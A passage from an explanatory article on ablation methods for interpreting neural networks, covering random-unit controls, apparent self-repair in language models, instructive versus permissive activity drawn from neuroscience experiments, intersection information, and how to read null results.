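Removing the selected 0.5% of units reduced accuracy more than five times as much as removing random ones. Removing the selected 5% reduced accuracy by 15 points, almost three times as much as removing the selected 0.5%, but removing random units caused a drop 84% as large. The 15-point drop is therefore the weaker evidence that the selected units matter, and this is only visible with the random control.

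The last row shows how much the replacement value can matter. The researchers set every ablated unit to one shared value, the mean over all units in all layers, instead of each unit's own mean. In most of the models this value was almost zero, so the operation was nearly the same as zeroing the units. In GPT-2 XL it was often clearly different from zero, which probably explains much of the extra damage from ablating random units.

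The averages also combine very different results across models. Setting 1% of units to zero lowered Gemma's score by 20.9 points and Mistral's by 12.7. The other five models' scores fell by only 3.9 points on average, and DeepSeek's fell by 0.8. The evidence that tuning identified important units is therefore strong for Gemma and Mistral and modest for the rest.

The search was very consistent. When the researchers selected units separately on two halves of the sentences, 63–95% were the same, depending on the pattern. The sets for different kinds of agreement, such as subject-verb and determiner-noun agreement, also overlapped more with one another than with the sets for other patterns. But patterns with more consistent units did not show significantly larger ablation effects, so consistent selection does not guarantee that the units matter.

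Ideally, the random units used as controls match the selected ones in number, layer and typical size of activity, and researchers draw many random sets to see how much the damage varies. In one of Mishra's larger models, removing one random attention head from an early layer lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, removing another raised it by 1.8, and removing a third lowered it by 45.4. With only one of these heads as a control, the conclusion would have depended on which head it was.

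A control can also change the interpretation of a trend. Removing all the logical units from Oskin's model raised the loss by 3.2 early in training and by 5.2 at the end. Removing the same number of ordinary units raised it by 1.1 early in training and by 4.6 at the end, so most of the increase was not specific to the logical units. Without this control, the model would seem to have come to depend more on the logical units in particular.

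Comparing the selected units with random ones, even well-matched ones, tests only whether the selected units matter more than average. To test whether they matter for one function in particular, researchers can compare them with units selected for a different function, as Han and colleagues did.

### Apparent self-repair

The rest of the network can also reduce the effect of an ablation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a method that might be expected to teach a network to cope with missing parts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads in several model families and also found self-repair. The repair was usually incomplete, varied greatly between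 prompts, and sometimes more than made up for the loss.

Rushing and Nanda identified two contributing mechanisms. One is the final normalisation step, which rescales the network's activity and so can amplify what remains after an ablation. The other is small sets of units that normally counteract the ablated head's contribution and do so less when the head is removed.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the second mechanism is not a repair. Suppose one unit adds 4 logits to the right answer and a later unit subtracts half of what the first adds, so the answer gains 2 logits overall. Removing the first unit takes away its 4 logits but also the later unit's subtraction of 2, so the answer loses only 2. The later unit has followed the same rule throughout, even though the network appears to have compensated for half the loss.

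Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true. In each model, swapping the activity of just one or two "core" units removed 53–57% of the model's preference for the right verdict. The researchers then gave the core different doses and measured the contribution E of later units and directions to the verdict. If these switched on only after damage, their contribution would stay flat at first and then rise. Instead, it mostly followed a straight line:

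E(λ) = c + γλ

where c and γ are constants for each unit or direction. In the example, c is 0 and γ is −2, so the later unit contributes −2 logits at a dose of 1, nothing at 0 and +2 at −1. Of 81 later units and directions, 52 had a clearly negative γ and so opposed the core, while 16 had a clearly positive γ and reinforced it. Lines fitted to the doses 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ well. The response levelled off beyond a full swap, so the formula doesn't cover extreme doses.

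The amount of apparent self-repair therefore depends on the size of the intervention, and studies that use zero, mean or swapped activity can report different amounts for the same network. This may partly explain why self-repair looked so variable in earlier work. However, the evidence comes mainly from one task with a one-word answer, and the researchers examined only units and directions linked to words for truth or falsehood. The share that opposes the core may be quite different elsewhere.

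In the example, ablation underestimates the first unit's direct contribution of 4 logits but correctly measures its net effect on the answer, which is 2 logits. If the later unit subtracted all 4, removing the first unit would not change the output, even though both units would be active and closely connected. Recording the activity of later units as well as the output during an ablation can reveal such cases.

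### What follows from a positive result

If removing a unit reliably changes an output, and changes it more than matched controls do, the output depends on that unit under the conditions tested. Hu and colleagues call this dependence causal relevance and distinguish it from the unit's causal role, which is the operation it performs.

Suddenly silencing a particular brain region in a zebra finch disrupts its song immediately, but after permanent damage to the same region the song recovers. The sudden change probably upsets other circuits that can produce the song once they have adjusted. An artificial network with fixed weights can't adjust in this way, so an ordinary ablation resembles the sudden silencing. Retraining the rest of the network without the unit would be closer to the permanent damage.

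*Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception* (Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) makes a related distinction between instructive and permissive activity. Instructive activity supplies the stimulus information an animal uses in a task. Permissive activity affects performance without supplying that information, as alertness does. A hidden unit that controls the overall strength of a network's activity could be permissive. Setting it to zero might ruin the network's predictions of grating direction, even if the unit carries no information about direction.

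Swapping activity can distinguish instructive units from permissive ones. While the network processes a grating that moves right, researchers can set the units to their usual values for leftward motion. If the network now predicts "left", the units are instructive. If it makes errors in all directions, they may be only permissive. Antverg and Belinkov produced wrong-gender errors in a language model, which is evidence that the units they changed were instructive.

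Panzeri and colleagues describe a similar experiment in which mice used their whiskers to locate a pole. Both the rate and the timing of spikes in the touch cortex carried information about the pole's position and the mouse's choice. When experimenters used light to activate cells in this area during whisking, the mice responded as if they had touched a pole. Adding information to the timing of the activity made no further difference, which suggests that the mice used the rate and not the timing.

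An imposed activity pattern can also have a large effect even if it hardly ever occurs naturally. Panzeri and colleagues recommend weighting the results by how often each pattern occurs in normal activity. Ablating hidden units has the same problem when it produces activity far outside the usual range.

### Intersection information

Searching for neurons by their mutual information with the stimulus ignores behaviour. Panzeri and colleagues propose looking instead for intersection information, the part of a neuron's information about the stimulus that also informs the animal's choice.

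A neuron can carry information about both the stimulus and the choice without any intersection information. Suppose a neuron has four levels of activity, one for each combination of the direction a grating moved (left or right) and the side the mouse happens to favour on that trial. If the mouse always chooses the side it favours, and that side is unrelated to the grating's direction, the neuron carries 1 bit about the direction and 1 bit about the choice. Its intersection information is zero because its information about the grating is unrelated to the choice.

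The simplest version of the measure is the share of trials on which the stimulus decoded from the neuron and the animal's choice are both correct. If decoding is correct on 70% of trials and the animal on 80%, both would be correct on 56% if the two were independent. A share of 65% would mean that the animal chooses correctly more often when decoding is correct.

Pica, Piasini and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant*, define a version in bits. For a stimulus S, a neural response R and a choice C, it is

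I_int = min{SI(C: S, R), SI(S: R, C)}

where SI(C: S, R) is the information about C that S and R share, meaning that one can get it from either of them. The second term is the corresponding information about S. Taking the smaller of the two ensures that intersection information never exceeds the mutual information between any two of the three variables. Pica and colleagues applied it to recordings from rats that told textures apart with their whiskers and from mice that judged where a sound came from. The table gives averages in thousandths of a bit:

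| Neural activity | About the stimulus | About the choice | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spike timing, rat touch cortex | 9 | 16 | 7 |
| Spike rate, rat touch cortex | 8.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Mouse auditory cortex | 10 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Mouse posterior parietal cortex | 5 | 6.4 | 3.6 |

Timing and rate carried about the same amount of information about the texture, so a search for stimulus information would rank them equally. But timing had more than twice as much intersection information. The auditory cortex carried at least as much information about the sound as the parietal cortex, but a smaller share of it was related to the mouse's choice. *MINT*, a software toolbox for analysing neural information, includes intersection information and applies it to data from mice that discriminate between tones.

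Intersection information is still a correlational measure. A neuron can score as highly as the neurons that drive the choice even if it only receives a copy of their information. Pica and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest combining the measure with interventions.

The measure could also help search hidden units, with the model's prediction in place of the animal's choice. In POYO+, S would be the true direction of the grating, R the unit's activity and C the predicted direction. This works only if the model makes mistakes, because if every prediction were correct, C would equal S and the measure would reduce to ordinary mutual information. POYO+ is right about 45% of the time, so it makes plenty of errors. Units with high intersection information would be better candidates for ablation than units that are merely tuned to direction, because their information is also related to the model's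 prediction.

### What follows from a null result

If removing a unit changes nothing measurable, that particular output probably did not need that particular unit under the conditions tested. It doesn't follow that the network makes no use of the variable the unit encodes. There are several other explanations, which call for different tests:

| Possible explanation | Test |
|---|---|
| Other units carry the same information | Remove groups of units, or a shared direction |
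| Later units cancel the change | Record their activity while varying the dose |
| The effect is below the measurement floor | Estimate the floor and repeat on separate halves of the data |
| The output is too broad, or the model can copy it | Measure an output that requires the variable |
| The replacement value was close to the unit's normal activity | Swap in the value from a contrasting input |

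Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of what to study, whether single units, directions or whole circuits, as a hypothesis. If a selective unit is dispensable, researchers should check whether the population as a whole still performs the computation. If a direction matters, they can ask whether a few units account for most of it.

A null result is more convincing if the same procedure can detect an effect that is known to exist. The version of POYO+ with a sparse autoencoder allows this check because the output weights determine exactly how much removing a feature changes each score. Suppose an ablation procedure reproduces these known effects, and researchers then remove all the activity in an earlier layer from which they can decode running speed. If the predictions of running speed hardly change, and the confidence interval rules out an effect large enough to matter, they can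 reasonably conclude that the model doesn't rely on that layer for running speed in those recordings. The model could still rely on the layer in other recordings, or get the same information by a route that bypasses it.
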